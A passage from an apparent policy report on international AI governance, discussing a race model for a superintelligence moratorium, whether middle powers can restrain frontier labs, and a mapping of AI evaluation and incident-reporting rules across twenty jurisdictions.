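Middle powers could change the values in this model, although they are not players in it. They could reduce *W* by promising to keep buying from whichever country comes second, and raise the superpowers' estimate of *C* by publishing convincing evidence of accidents. Trusted inspectors would help most in the middle range, where each side would pause if it could be sure the other would too. By contrast, Roussel and colleagues expect that more states joining the race would leave less room for a moratorium, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

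The numbers are not forecasts, because the 15% risk is a judgment based on surveys of researchers and the model assumes that pausing removes the risk entirely. In the model, each state moves once, knows *C* and acts as a single person, and the race ends when someone wins. Real governments face elections, and a loser could build its own superintelligence later. Roussel and colleagues cite scientists' warnings and opinion polls as evidence that fear of losing control is rising, but concede that the room for a moratorium still looks limited. The model also leaves verification unsolved, and without it a government might suspect that its rival was only pretending to pause.

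### Can a dependent state restrain its supplier?

Leicht doubts that middle powers can restrain frontier development at all. As Schwab and colleagues summarize his argument, the EU's AI Act has faltered, enforcing it against frontier labs is politically fragile, and no international instrument can bind an American government that treats control of its own AI as a strategic necessity. Europe could once set rules for foreign technology companies partly because few people paid attention, but now more people do. Leicht thinks further attempts to restrain frontier development are counterproductive and that middle powers should instead govern how people use AI.

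The events of 2026 mostly support his view of governments. Allies could not get an exemption from the June order, and Washington signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call. His case is weaker for companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made commitments in Paris without their own government requiring it. Those commitments are modest, but a shared incident report or an outside test can still reveal a danger early.

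Schwab and colleagues argue that although middle powers can't write treaties that bind the labs, they can build the systems such treaties would need. They cite work by Chatham House, which expects meaningful global coordination only after an AI crisis has crossed borders, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If that is right, testing methods and reporting channels are worth having ready even though nobody can enforce them now. It would also help if middle powers did at home what they ask of others.

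Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped have provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. So far, these provisions rarely bind the companies that build the models.

| What the mapping covers | What Schwab and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Evaluation and verification | 136 provisions, six of them in binding law |
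| Who does the testing | 90 provisions include self-assessment; 30 allow an independent third party |
| Risk assessments | Fewer than a quarter must go to a named authority |
| Prohibitions | They target uses nearly four times as often as capabilities |
| Public evaluation bodies | Almost none has power to act on its findings |

Only the EU's AI Act and South Korea's Framework Act legally require companies to evaluate the AI models they build. Schwab and colleagues count only the EU requirement in their abstract. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the only binding international treaty on AI, covers AI systems in general and adds no duties specific to general-purpose models.

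Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE are the six non-EU countries in the sample that backed the September call for mandatory testing. None of them requires developers to test their models. South Africa withdrew its draft policy in April and has no rules for general-purpose AI. Kenya has gone furthest, though only with a bill, which would impose duties on AI providers and have a regulator accredit their auditors. If parliament passes the bill with those duties intact, Kenya will be the first of the six to require from AI companies some of what its president signed up to in September.
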